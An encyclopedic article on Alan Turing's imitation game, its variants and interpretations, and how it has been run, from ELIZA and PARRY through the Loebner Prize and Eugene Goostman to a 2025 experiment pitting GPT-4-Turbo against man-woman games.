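# The Turing test with one interrogator and two witnesses, and how researchers have varied it

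## What game did Turing propose in 1950?

The Turing test is a way to find out whether people can tell a machine from a human by conversation alone. Someone types questions to players out of sight, reads their typed replies, and then says who or what was answering. Alan Turing (1912–1954), the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, an article published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in October 1950. He called it the "imitation game", and the name "Turing test" came later.

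In 1950, Turing was at the University of Manchester, which had one of the few working electronic computers in the world. People had begun to argue about whether such machines could think. Turing wrote that settling this question by looking at how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think" would amount to holding an opinion poll. He proposed replacing it with a question about how a game would turn out.

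Researchers have since used a confusing variety of names for the parts of the game. The *interrogator* is the player who asks the questions and gives the verdict. A *witness* is a hidden player, human or machine, who answers. Both words are Turing's. In a *two-witness test* the interrogator questions one human and one machine and says which is the human. Many papers call this a three-party test because they count the interrogator. In a *one-witness test* the interrogator questions a single witness and says whether it is a human or a machine. A machine's *win rate* in a two-witness test is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human. The interrogator's *accuracy* is the share of correct verdicts, so a win rate of 30% means an accuracy of 70%. An interrogator who guesses will be right half the time.

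### A man, a woman and an interrogator

Turing first describes the game with three people and no machine. Player A is a man, player B is a woman, and C, the interrogator, can be either. C sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must work out which is the man and which is the woman. C knows from the start that there is exactly one of each. At the end, C must name one label as the man and the other as the woman (p. 433), and cannot answer "both are women" or "I can't tell".

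A tries to make C identify the witnesses wrongly, while B tries to help C. If C asks about the length of his hair, A might describe a shingled cut, a short women's style of the period, with strands of about nine inches. Turing thinks B's best strategy is "probably to give truthful answers". She can say that she is the real woman and that C should ignore A, but this doesn't help because A can type the same thing.

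The interrogator and witnesses communicate in writing so that the witnesses' voices don't help identify them. Turing preferred a teleprinter (a typewriter that sends text down a wire) "communicating between the two rooms" (p. 434), but a go-between could carry the questions and answers instead. If there are only two rooms, A and B presumably share one. Turing doesn't say whether they can read each other's replies.

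### A machine in place of the man

On page 434, Turing moves from the parlour game to machines. He asks, "What will happen when a machine takes the part of A in this game?" He then asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as when a man and a woman play. He replaces "Can machines think?" with these two questions.

Read literally, the proposal compares two error rates. If interrogators name the wrong player in 30 of every 100 games between a man and a woman, a machine does as well as the man if they also choose wrongly in 30 of every 100 games when it takes his part. That 30% win rate is well below the 50% expected if interrogators guessed at random. If men succeeded in only 10 games of 100, the machine would need only 10. Researchers would therefore have to run the games between men and women first to find the target. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, an annotated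 edition of Turing's papers, accordingly treats the man-woman game as the reference point for judging the computer, though scholars dispute whether Turing meant it to be more than an illustration.

The text is not quite consistent about the human witness either. On page 434, the machine replaces A, which would leave a woman playing B. On page 442, Turing describes "the part of B being taken by a man", so the interrogator must tell a machine from a man.

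Turing allowed only digital computers to play as the machine. He had first thought of admitting machines built with any kind of engineering, and he also wanted to allow for machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked. But he worried that someone might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, and he did not want to call that building a thinking machine (p. 436).

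The interrogator may raise almost any subject but cannot see, touch or hear the witnesses, or demand "practical demonstrations" of anything they claim about themselves. Turing wanted the game to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones, and he saw no point in penalising a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest. His sample questions on pages 434 and 435 cover poetry, chess and arithmetic. The witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, saying it never could write poetry. It solves a small chess problem after 15 seconds. When asked to add 34957 and 70764, it waits about half a minute and answers 105621.

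The correct sum is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, but on page 448 he considers the objection that an interrogator could expose a computer by giving it arithmetic problems. He replies that a machine programmed for the game "would deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". Deception is therefore part of the design. On page 435, Turing assumes that the machine's best strategy is to give the answers a man would naturally give, and he does not go further into the theory of the game.

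Turing had a real experiment in mind, with many games and a count of the results, but he set it fifty years off and left most of its details unwritten. On page 436 he imagines a reader asking why not try it at once, with a number of interrogators and statistics on how often they got it right. He answers that his question is about computers one could imagine, whatever the existing ones can do. Near the end, on page 455, he writes that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described".

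### The forecast of five minutes and 70 per cent

The paper's best-known numbers come from a forecast on page 442. Turing believed that "in about fifty years' time" programmers would be able to make computers play so well that, after asking questions for five minutes, an average interrogator would identify the witnesses correctly at most 70 per cent of the time. In a two-witness test, this means the computer would win at least 30 per cent of the time. Copeland notes that some commentators have reversed the forecast, reporting that Turing expected computers to deceive the interrogator 70 per cent of the time.

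Turing's forecast also included a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or roughly 125 megabytes, though people quote this figure less often. It was some six thousand times the capacity he gave for the Manchester machine, about 165,000 digits. He did not think the machines needed to be any faster. He thought the difficulty lay in writing the program, and estimated on page 455 that about sixty people working steadily for the fifty years might manage it if they discarded none of their work.

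The time limit and the percentage are part of Turing's forecast, which does not mention the man-woman game. The question on page 434 includes neither number, only the comparison with that game. Whether the 70 per cent figure is also a pass mark is disputed.

### Chess in 1948, a jury in 1952

Turing described versions of the game both before and after 1950. Copeland finds a restricted form of it in the closing paragraphs of "Intelligent Machinery", a technical report that Turing wrote in 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory in London. In this version, the only conversation is a game of chess. One person plays against an unseen opponent and tries to tell whether the moves come from another human player or from a "paper machine", a set of written rules that somebody works through by hand. Turing wanted the person deciding to be a "rather poor" player, presumably because a strong one would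 have spotted the rules. Just beforehand, he explains that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself, and that we are little tempted to see intelligence in behaviour we can predict.

The 1950 paper also briefly describes a version with one witness. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in a lecture the year before that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing answers on page 446 that the game "with the player B omitted" is already commonly used as the *viva voce*, the oral examination teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it like a parrot. In his invented example, the examiner asks a sonnet-writer why a line of Shakespeare's compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. The witness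 replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness says that the phrase means a typical one. The examiner has no second witness for comparison and must decide whether one set of answers is good enough.

Turing used the same comparison in a 1951 radio talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", where he pictured a *viva voce* with typewritten questions and answers. He thought that by the end of the century a machine could probably give answers that made it extremely difficult for people to guess whether a man or a machine was replying.

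Turing gave his fullest account of a one-witness test in another broadcast, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), which the BBC's Third Programme aired on 14 and 23 January. The other speakers were Geoffrey Jefferson; Max Newman, the mathematician who had brought Turing to Manchester; and the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who led the conversation. In the transcript, on pages 494 to 505 of Copeland's edition, Turing changes several of the rules.

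A jury takes the place of the lone interrogator, and its members "should not be expert about machines". They question one witness at a time. They can ask anything, including what the witness had for breakfast, and can make accusations as a barrister would, such as that the witness is only pretending to be a man. The machine may wait before answering or make spelling mistakes. To pass, it has to deceive "a considerable proportion" of the jury. Turing saw that a cautious juror who meets one witness at a time could answer "machine" every time, so he has each jury judge many times and sometimes question a real man. Copeland still prefers the 1950 arrangement, in which the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human and so cannot call both of them machines.

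Newman then said that such a match must be a long way off if the machine was to stand any chance "with no questions barred". Turing agreed: "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say."

That forecast is hard to reconcile with the fifty years he gave in 1950 and the end of the century he named in 1951. Copeland explains the difference by supposing that Turing had a more demanding kind of success in mind in 1952, and restates the later forecast as a claim that machines will not match the results of the man-woman game before 2052. This is possible, but Turing did not mention the man-woman game in describing the jury test, and the 1950 rules did not bar any subject from the questioning either. The 1952 forecast was also a spoken reply to a colleague's aside, so it may not support such a specific reading.

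### What Turing fixed and what he left open

Anyone running the test has to settle many details that Turing left open. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), which reports a two-witness experiment, calls the 1950 paper "famously vague" about procedure and says Turing doesn't specify who should take part, how much they should know about one another, or what incentives they should have. This criticism is slightly unfair about interrogators, since the 1950 forecast refers to an "average" one and the 1952 jury excludes experts on machines, but it is fair on the other points. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), which proposes a stricter protocol, finds the 1952 version even less detailed.

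The table sets the 1950 and 1952 descriptions against the decisions that they leave to the experimenter.

| Choice | What Turing fixed | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| Interrogator | One person of either sex, "average" in the forecast (1950); a jury of people not expert about machines (1952) | Age, education, practice at the game, familiarity with the particular machine |
| Witnesses | One human and one digital computer together (1950); one witness at a time, sometimes a real man (1952) | Which human to choose; what the players know about one another; whether the witnesses see each other's replies |
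| Length | Five minutes of questioning, in the 1950 forecast only | Any limit in the rules themselves; whether the five minutes cover both witnesses or each one |
| Number of games | Several interrogators and a count of right answers (1950); "quite a number" of rounds for each jury (1952) | Any actual number; how many of the 1952 rounds should have a real man in them |
| Rewards | Nothing | Whether interrogators gain by being right, or human witnesses by being believed |
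| Human witness's instructions | Help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth (1950) | How hard to try, and whether to prepare |
| Machine's instructions | Answer as a man naturally would; pauses and deliberate mistakes are fair play | What sort of person to imitate, and how much help the programmers may give |
| Scoring | Wrong verdicts as often as in the man-woman game (1950); "a considerable proportion" of the jury deceived (1952) | What proportion is "considerable"; how close the two error rates must be |

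## Should the machine be compared with a man imitating a woman?

Turing lets a machine take the man's part in his parlour game but does not say whether anything else changes. The man was trying to pass for a woman. The machine might have to do the same, or it might only have to pass for a human being. It is also unclear whether the games between men and women are only an illustration or half of the experiment.

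In *Turing's two tests for intelligence*, the philosopher Susan Sterrett (2000) argued that Turing had described two tests and wrongly treated them as equivalent. She calls them the "original imitation game" test, in which the machine plays against a woman and tries to pass for one, and the "standard Turing test", in which it plays against a human and tries to pass for human. Copeland accepts the standard game but uses the man-woman game to set the pass mark.

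| Reading | Machine tries to pass for | Human witness | The machine passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original imitation game | A woman | A woman | Interrogators pick it as the woman at least as often as they pick a man in the same part |
| Standard game | A human | A man or a woman | Interrogators pick it as the human often enough, by a pass mark from somewhere else |
| Standard game with a man-woman pass mark | A human | A man or a woman | Interrogators go wrong at least as often as they do in the man-woman game |

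### The machine as a woman

Sterrett's test requires two sets of games. Men play against women in one set, a machine plays against women in the other, and in both the interrogator has to find the woman. The experimenter then compares the percentage of games in which interrogators mistook the man for the woman with the percentage in which they mistook the machine for the woman.

This is the plainest reading of page 434, where Turing swaps one player and mentions no other change. He doesn't say whether the interrogator should know that a machine is playing. An interrogator who knew would probably stop asking about hair and start setting arithmetic problems, so the two sets of games would no longer be alike.

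Sterrett argues that the original game is the better test of intelligence, whether or not it is the one Turing meant. Twenty years later, in *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test*, she repeated that she had never claimed to know which test he meant. Her argument is that people in ordinary conversation often answer out of habit, with little thought, but a man pretending to be a woman can't rely on habit. If somebody asks about his hair, he has to notice that the first answer that comes to mind may give him away, hold it back and make up a better one. The machine has to do the same sort of work, but the human witness in the standard game can answer out of habit.

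Gender suits Sterrett's purpose because it shapes much of how people speak, but she doesn't think the test needs it. She compares the game to *To Tell the Truth*, a television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and a panel had to find the real one. In one episode the contestants claimed to be a sponge diver from Florida, and a panelist asked one of the impostors to name the most dangerous enemy he met while diving. He answered "our carelessness", then named sharks and barracudas when pressed, and added that nothing was really dangerous. Sterrett found this laughably desperate, but three of the four panelists voted for him because he knew what they would believe, even though he knew little about sponge diving.

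She sees two further advantages. A machine can beat the human standard even when both do badly, for example by succeeding in 3% of its games when men succeed in 1% of theirs. The comparison should also cancel out differences between interrogators, because an interrogator's skill at spotting impostors will affect the results of men and machines alike.

Both advantages are less secure than they look. A machine can win the standard game more than half the time, and some language models have since done so, though Sterrett could fairly reply that the person such a machine beats isn't attempting the same task. Her point about interrogators has a bigger problem, because it assumes that people who are good at spotting men who are imitating women are also good at spotting machines. An interrogator may know how women tend to write without knowing what mistakes chatbots make.

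### The machine as a human

Most of Turing's other remarks count against the reading in which the machine impersonates a woman. Copeland points to the sentence on page 442 in which a man takes the part of B. He also cites the 1951 radio talk, in which the machine has to "imitate a brain", and the 1952 broadcast, in which it has to "pretend to be a man".

The 1950 paper has more evidence of the same kind. Turing assumes the machine's best strategy is to answer as a man naturally would, which would be a terrible strategy for a machine posing as a woman. The critic on page 448 hopes to use arithmetic to tell "the machine from the man". On page 441, Turing even gives the part of B to another machine and has a digital computer, as A, mimic it so exactly that the interrogator can't tell them apart. By then he seems to be using "imitation game" for any contest in which A imitates whatever B is.

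In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot finds the arguments for the standard reading persuasive, and credits them to three other philosophers, Copeland, Moor and Piccinini. Turing's text does favour that reading, but Turing himself had doubts about whether the test is fair. He concedes on page 435 that a man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because slow and inaccurate arithmetic would expose him at once. A machine that thinks might likewise fail because it thinks in a way quite unlike a man. Turing calls this objection "a very strong one" and answers only that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game satisfactorily anyway.

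The best argument for the standard game is that it directly tests what people usually want to know, which is whether interrogators can tell the machine from a person. It also needs only one set of games. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, called the man-woman game a "red herring". But without that game for comparison, the experimenter still has to decide how many wins are enough. The obvious candidates are chance level and the 30% in Turing's forecast.

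Copeland rejects 30% as the pass mark. In the HuffPost article *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*, written after reports that a chatbot had convinced 33% of judges in London that it was human, he complained that the organisers had mistaken Turing's prediction about the year 2000 for a criterion. He said they had ignored Turing's "own careful specification" of a pass.

### The man-woman game as the pass mark

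Copeland is referring to the comparison of error rates that Turing specifies on page 434. Turing made this comparison part of his substitute for "Can machines think?", so an experimenter who omits it is asking only part of his question. Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’*, also takes the passage to mean that a machine does well if it fools interrogators at least as often as the man did.

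Copeland's test combines the scoring from page 434 with the machine's opponent from page 442, a combination Turing never spells out. It also compares mistakes about two different things. Copeland's interrogators look for a woman in half of the games and a human in the rest, while Sterrett's look for a woman in every game. It isn't obvious why men's skill at passing as women should determine how well a machine must pass as a person.

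It is reasonable to compare the machine with a man imitating a woman because he is a thinking being who also has to persuade a suspicious reader, in writing, that he is something he isn't. His score gives the machine a target that real people have reached, which is better than picking a round number. But the target will change depending on who plays. Ideas about how women write have changed since 1950, and so has the amount of practice men have at typing to strangers. Researchers therefore have to run the man-woman games to find the current target.

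### Thirty-seven games of each kind

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, ran both computer games and man-woman games. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 210 people at the University of Canterbury for 42 games of each kind. They excluded two games because OpenAI's servers failed and eight because players misunderstood their roles, which left 185 people and 37 games of each kind. Following Turing's rule for the 1952 jury, they kept people from the computer science and philosophy departments out of the computer games, and they likewise kept psychology experts out of the man-woman games.

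The interrogator sat in one room with two laptops, one for each witness, and the human witnesses typed from another. In the man-woman games a temporary wall divided the witnesses' room. Players took turns, so nobody could send a second message before a reply to the first had arrived. There was no time limit. Once interrogators had decided, they stuck a note on each laptop, reading "COMPUTER" and "HUMAN" or "Man" and "Woman", and left the room, and the verdict became final when they closed the door.

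The researchers used GPT-4-Turbo, a large language model from OpenAI, as the computer. (A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and people can instruct it to hold a conversation.) They chose it over GPT-4 because it cost less. Their persona prompt, the written instructions for what kind of person the model should play, described a student at the University of Canterbury with a unisex name who knew only English. They told the model to reply in formal language, use at most two sentences, and rarely ask questions back. If asked whether it was a robot, it had to deny this in one sentence. They also told it to make frequent grammatical errors and leave out needless punctuation.

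This isn't a promising disguise. Few students chat in formal answers of one or two sentences, and the grammatical errors don't fit the formality. The researchers also instructed the model to "make a time delay" before answering. A model that only produces text can't delay its own replies, so the chat software would have to do it, and the article describes no such feature. If the replies came within seconds, interrogators could have identified the machine by its speed alone. The researchers asked interrogators to explain their verdicts, but the article doesn't report the explanations.

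| | Man-woman game | Computer game |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 16 of 37 (43%) | 36 of 37 (97%) |
| Mean length | 24 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Median length | 24 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Players' average age | 27 | 22 |
| Largest field of study | Computer and data science (55%) | Psychology (42%) |

GPT-4-Turbo won one game, while the men won 21, or 57%. Those counts make the odds of a correct verdict about 47 times higher in the computer games (the article gives 42.86, which doesn't match its own figures). The model failed badly by Copeland's scoring, and with a win rate below 3% it would also have failed by Turing's 30% mark. The two games drew on different groups of students, which could matter in a close result, but it's hard to believe that this raised the rate of correct verdicts from 43% to 97%.

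The result is solid for this model with this prompt, but one model playing one character can't support Temtsin and colleagues' broader conclusion that recent claims about language models passing the test are "unsupported". GPT-4-Turbo dates from late 2023, and later models with other personas have passed two-witness tests. Temtsin and colleagues say that such tests need to be repeated regularly. They also suspect that the persona helped GPT-4 pass a one-witness test that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran in 2024, where it played a young person who used slang and didn't take the game very seriously. If so, a stiff persona can presumably hurt a model's performance.

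### Could chance replace the man-woman game?

The interrogators' 43% in the man-woman game did not differ significantly from 50% (p = 0.413). Temtsin and colleagues therefore suggest that future researchers could skip the man-woman games and use chance level as the pass mark, at least under conditions like theirs. Each of those games needs three people and a good deal of scheduling. Using chance level also makes sense in principle, because if a man imitated a woman perfectly, the interrogator could only guess and would be right about half the time.

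But 37 games are too few to show that interrogators are right 50% of the time. They were right in 16 games, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 59%. Men's true win rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 71%, and this is the rate a machine has to match. That range includes 50%, but a machine that won half its games would fall well short if the men's rate were 71%.

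The small sample is also a problem if "no significant difference" counts as a pass. The men won 21 of 37 games, and a machine that won only 13 of 37 would not have differed significantly from them at the usual 5% threshold. A machine could therefore pass because the researchers had run too few games to detect that it was worse than the men.

### Did short games cause the earlier passes?

Temtsin and colleagues blame five-minute limits for much of machines' success in other researchers' tests, because they think the limits stop interrogators from probing further. Only 4 of Temtsin and colleagues' 74 games lasted five minutes or less, so people wanted longer when given the choice. But this doesn't show that they needed the extra time, and the length of a game did not predict whether the verdict was right (p = 0.172).

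The lack of an effect also doesn't show that the five-minute limit makes no difference. Interrogators stopped when they liked, so those who spotted the computer at once could finish early and be right, while those who were struggling continued. They also gave only one wrong verdict in the computer games, so there were almost no errors for time to explain. To measure the effect of a limit, researchers have to impose different limits on comparable games.

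The man-woman games took significantly longer, which Temtsin and colleagues take as a sign that they were harder. Given the scores, they probably were, but they may also have taken longer because interrogators had to wait for two people to type instead of one. The average computer game lasted 14 minutes across both conversations, so each witness got perhaps seven minutes.

For researchers who can't run games without a time limit, Temtsin and colleagues suggest treating 44 minutes as nearly unlimited, because 97% of their games would have fitted within it. They recommend 24 to 34 minutes as a practical compromise, or 14 to 23 if the experimenter uses chance as the benchmark. These figures are useful for scheduling, but they come from how long people chose to play and don't measure how long an interrogator needs to get the answer right.

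### What a pass would mean

A machine that passes Sterrett's test has matched men at imitating a woman, which takes thought, but it may still be easy to catch. In her example, the machine passes by fooling interrogators 3% of the time, compared with 1% for the men, even though interrogators pick the real woman over the machine 97% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo did not take this test at Canterbury, because nobody asked it to play a woman.

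In the standard game, a machine passes if interrogators can't tell it from a human as reliably as the pass mark demands. The result depends on the interrogators and the human witnesses as well as the machine. Collins (2026), in *Stuck in the Turing Matrix*, an essay on how people judge AI in everyday life, describes the original game as one of deception and the standard game as mainly one of authenticity, in which the interrogator has to decide whether to accept the computer as a thinking agent. This distinction is slightly too sharp, because the machine in the standard game also has to deceive, and the interrogator can pick it as the human without forming any view about whether it thinks.

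Under Copeland's scoring, a machine passes if it fools interrogators as often as men do when they pretend to be women. Proudfoot thinks this would be enough to call the machine intelligent, because on her interpretation of Turing, whether something thinks depends partly on how an average interrogator responds to it. But the standard the machine has to meet depends on how well the men do. If the men at Canterbury had won only 4 of their 37 games, a machine that interrogators caught nine times in ten would have passed. They won 21, so to match them a machine would have had to be judged human more often than the actual human was.

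## How were Turing tests run before large language models?

Turing imagined his experiment taking place fifty years in the future, but programs that could hold a typed conversation appeared within twenty. They understood very little, and their programmers learned to give them characters that made their strange answers seem natural. Such programs were still winning contests this way in the 2010s.

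### ELIZA and PARRY

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the best known of these programs, ELIZA, in 1966. In its most famous role, it played a psychotherapist who turns the patient's remarks into questions. ELIZA searched each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it, swapped the pronouns and fitted the pieces into a ready-made reply. If somebody typed "I am worried about my brother", ELIZA could match "I am", change "my" to "your" in the rest and add it to "How long have you been". The reply, "How long have you been worried about your brother?", sounds attentive, but ELIZA would have handled a nonsense word in place of "worried" the same way. When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

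Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, built PARRY, a program that played a paranoid patient. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) explains how it worked. PARRY looked for word patterns that marked the interviewer's sentence as malevolent, benevolent or neutral, then adjusted three numbers that stood for fear, anger and mistrust. An insult raised anger, a threat raised fear, and either one raised mistrust. PARRY then picked a prepared sentence to suit the three numbers and the topic. If it recognised nothing, it might ask what the interviewer meant or change the subject, as a suspicious patient might.

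*A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) reports the first experiment. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a hospital patient and PARRY by teletype, and rated how paranoid each reply was on a scale from 0 to 9. Nobody told them that one patient was a program, because Colby's team had found that people who knew this asked questions designed to expose the machine. An assistant corrected the psychiatrists' spelling before their messages reached PARRY. The team then sent transcripts to 105 other psychiatrists, again without mentioning a computer, and 33 returned usable ratings.

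Of the 41 raters, 15 found PARRY more paranoid than the patient, 20 found it less paranoid, and six rated the two equally paranoid. Colby and colleagues took this fairly even split as evidence of a good simulation, but they had pooled two versions of the program. Raters usually saw a difference between each version and the patient, but the differences cancelled out when pooled. They found the strongly paranoid version more paranoid than the patient by 11 to 2, and the milder version less paranoid by 18 to 4.

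None of these raters had to say who was human. Colby and Hilf put that question to a new group of 100 psychiatrists, mailing them pairs of transcripts, one from a patient and one from PARRY. Forty-one replied, and 21 of them (51%) identified the program correctly. They then asked 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, who might be better at recognising a program. Sixty-seven replied, and 32 (48%) were right.

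Both groups did no better than guessing, but the conditions favored PARRY. The readers knew about the program but couldn't question it, and the interviewers who questioned it didn't know a program was involved. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews themselves.

The choice of patient also helped, because people expect irrelevant answers from such a character, and the program's failures look like part of the character. Weizenbaum mocked the experiment by announcing a program that simulated an autistic child by never responding, and ran on a typewriter with no computer attached. The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber retells the joke in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) and calls the trick of picking such a character "PARRY's finesse".

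### The Loebner Prize

In 1985 Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, told his friend Robert Epstein, a psychologist, that somebody should turn the Turing test into an annual contest. Loebner later pledged $100,000 for the first program to pass. Epstein and a committee that included Weizenbaum and the philosophers Daniel Dennett and W. V. Quine spent almost two years on the rules. Epstein's 1992 account of the planning opens the collection *Parsing the Turing Test* (edited by Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009).

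The committee rejected Turing's arrangement of one human and one machine because the organisers would have needed equally convincing human opponents to be fair to every program, and the results would not have ranked the programs against one another. Instead, each interrogator would talk at a row of terminals, rank them from least to most human, and draw a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. The ranking decided the yearly prize. To pass, a program needed a median rank equal to or better than that of a human witness.

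The committee also expected open conversation to expose the programs immediately, so it limited each terminal to one topic and told interrogators not to use "trickery or guile". It recruited the interrogators through a newspaper advertisement and excluded people with expertise in computing.

The first contest took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. Faulty equipment prevented two of the four human witnesses from taking part, leaving ten interrogators with six programs and two people. Interrogators were supposed to spend about 15 minutes at each terminal. Shieber, a referee, says the organisers cut this to about seven minutes, while Epstein says 13. The time stamps on the transcripts they quote span an hour and three-quarters, which fits Epstein's figure better.

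The two people finished first and second, but five of the ten interrogators classed the best program as human. Joseph Weintraub, who wrote it, had chosen "whimsical conversation" as its topic. The program repeated people's sentences back to them with the pronouns swapped, much as ELIZA had, and when one interrogator complained, it apologised and blamed a missing electronic organizer. Shieber saw this as the trick PARRY had used, since talking nonsense doesn't expose a program that is supposed to be whimsical. He thought Weintraub had exploited the rules elegantly and deserved the $1,500 and the bronze medal. The audience, which followed the conversations on large screens, was harder to fool, and only 5 of the 77 people who handed in forms called the program human. Epstein suggests that being able to talk to one another helped them.

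The third contest still had set topics, as Education Week (1994) reported. The committee ran one more contest, then disbanded while planning the fifth because Loebner wanted rule changes that its members disliked. The end of set topics is usually dated to that fifth contest, in 1995, although *Human-Computer Conversation* (1999) says that conversation had been unrestricted only "for the last two years". Loebner had good reason to drop set topics, because a program could win thanks to a well-chosen topic, as he argued in *How to Hold a Turing Test Contest* (2009).

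Interrogators continued to rank the witnesses for some years. Salon (1997) published an account by a woman who was the only human alongside five programs, and five interrogators ranked all six. From 2004 Loebner went back to the arrangement that the first committee had rejected, in which one program and one person answered at the same time. The conversations lasted five minutes in the 2008 final and 25 minutes in the 2010s. At the last contest, in 2019, members of the public voted for their favourite program and there were no human witnesses, so it was no longer a Turing test.

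The best program each year won a bronze medal. Loebner reserved a silver medal for a program that passed in text and a gold medal, with the $100,000, for one that could also handle sound and pictures. Loebner (2001) recalled that the sound and picture requirement set off "a fire storm of protest" among AI researchers online. Nobody won the silver or the gold.

The later winners still relied on prepared replies, but had many more of them. Richard Wallace, whose program A.L.I.C.E. won the bronze three times, reports in Epstein and colleagues' collection that about 2,000 words covered 95% of the first words people typed to it. Casual chat is repetitive enough for a patient programmer to anticipate much of it. Wallace complains that, instead of chatting casually, Loebner's interrogators asked what the letter M looks like upside down, or which room Mary is in if she is mowing the lawn.

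### Shieber's springs and Mozart's coach

Shieber thought the contest should not exist. He objected that assigning topics limited what people talked about without making the task any simpler. It was also unclear what a topic covered, such as whether a question about marmosets in the Washington zoo was a question about Washington. In 1991 somebody asked the witness whose topic was Shakespeare why people called Mario Cuomo, the governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson". The referees couldn't agree whether this was allowed, and she answered "His brooding" and carried on. Turing had wanted the interrogator to be able to ask about almost anything, and Shieber argued that success under narrower rules no longer showed what Turing had wanted to show.

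Shieber also argued that a prize only works when the goal is slightly beyond existing technology. Henry Kremer's 1959 prize for human-powered flight met that condition, and a team won it in 1977. If somebody had offered an annual flying prize in Leonardo da Vinci's day, Shieber wrote, the first winner would have worn springs on his shoes and the next would have worn bigger ones. Studying anatomy and the flight of birds would have been more useful, but it wouldn't have produced a winning entry within a year.

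Loebner replied in *why a loebner prize* that his main aim had been to develop the test itself, which people had discussed for decades without trying it. He took the word "lessons" in Shieber's title as proof that the contest had taught something. He said that holding the contest every year gave entrants time for long projects, and that weak early winners would encourage others to compete. He also defended the idea of a spring-making contest, which he argued might have spared Mozart the pain he complained of after riding the mail coach to Vienna in 1781.

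Loebner was right that running the test would expose problems nobody had solved on paper, since the committee had spent months working out how to score it. Shieber was also right that the contest would do little for AI research, because a researcher with a ten-year project gains little from an annual prize that somebody else can win with a larger stock of jokes. Dennett, who chaired the committee for several years, wrote that passing the test took "too much Disney and not enough science" to interest the best laboratories (quoted in Salon, 2003). The language models that eventually passed two-witness tests came out of research on predicting text, in which the contest had no obvious part.

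### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading and his colleague Huma Shah wanted to follow Turing's description more closely. They tied their first large series of tests to the 2008 Loebner Prize, which Reading hosted, and ran another in 2012 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre where Turing had worked. The third took place on 6 and 7 June 2014 at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) describes it in detail.

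Thirty interrogators took part, five in each of six sessions. Each interrogator held five paired chats, meeting all five programs once and a different human witness every time, for a total of 150 paired chats, 30 per program. The two witnesses appeared side by side on a split screen and shared the five minutes, so an interrogator who divided the time equally had two and a half minutes for each. The interrogators knew that one witness was human and the other a machine, and could ask about anything as long as they were polite. The human witnesses were unpaid and were told to be themselves without revealing who they were.

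Eugene Goostman, a program by Vladimir Veselov and his team, did best. Ten of its 30 interrogators (33%) failed to identify it as a machine. The other programs scored 27%, 20%, 13% and 7%. Eugene had scored 29% in an earlier test at Bletchley Park, according to *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, a post on a blog about the 2014 tests.

Eugene played a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine. His age and nationality excused gaps in his knowledge and mistakes in his English, as paranoia had excused PARRY's changes of subject. The character also made rudeness plausible. When asked what he had eaten for breakfast, Eugene accused the interrogator of giving him the third degree. When asked his weight, he cited his grandfather's advice about not volunteering information.

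Warwick and Shah note that in most of the ten successful chats, Eugene never revealed the basis of his character. The interrogators seem to have supplied part of it themselves. Six of the ten called the program human, and four of those six thought it was a non-native speaker of English, though Eugene had told only one of the four where he came from. Another interrogator thought the program was a teenage girl.

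The program's other main trick was to keep asking about the interrogator's job or home town, which used up time because people politely answered. Although Eugene replied within seconds, these ten interrogators each sent it only four to nine messages, too few to pursue an evasive answer very far.

### Was it a pass?

Warwick announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. In a statement in The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer program passes Turing test*, he stressed that the conversations were unrestricted, that the event involved more simultaneous comparisons than ever before, and that outsiders had verified it. Warwick and Shah add that they kept to Turing's five minutes and recruited a wide variety of people to approximate Turing's "average interrogator". These were improvements on the early Loebner contests.

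Copeland objected that the organisers had mistaken Turing's prediction about the year 2000 for a criterion for passing the test, and Warwick and Shah's report supports him. They quote the prediction and then restate it "more simply" as a rule that a machine passes if interrogators are wrong more than 30% of the time. They ran no man-woman games, so they had no error rate to compare with Eugene's.

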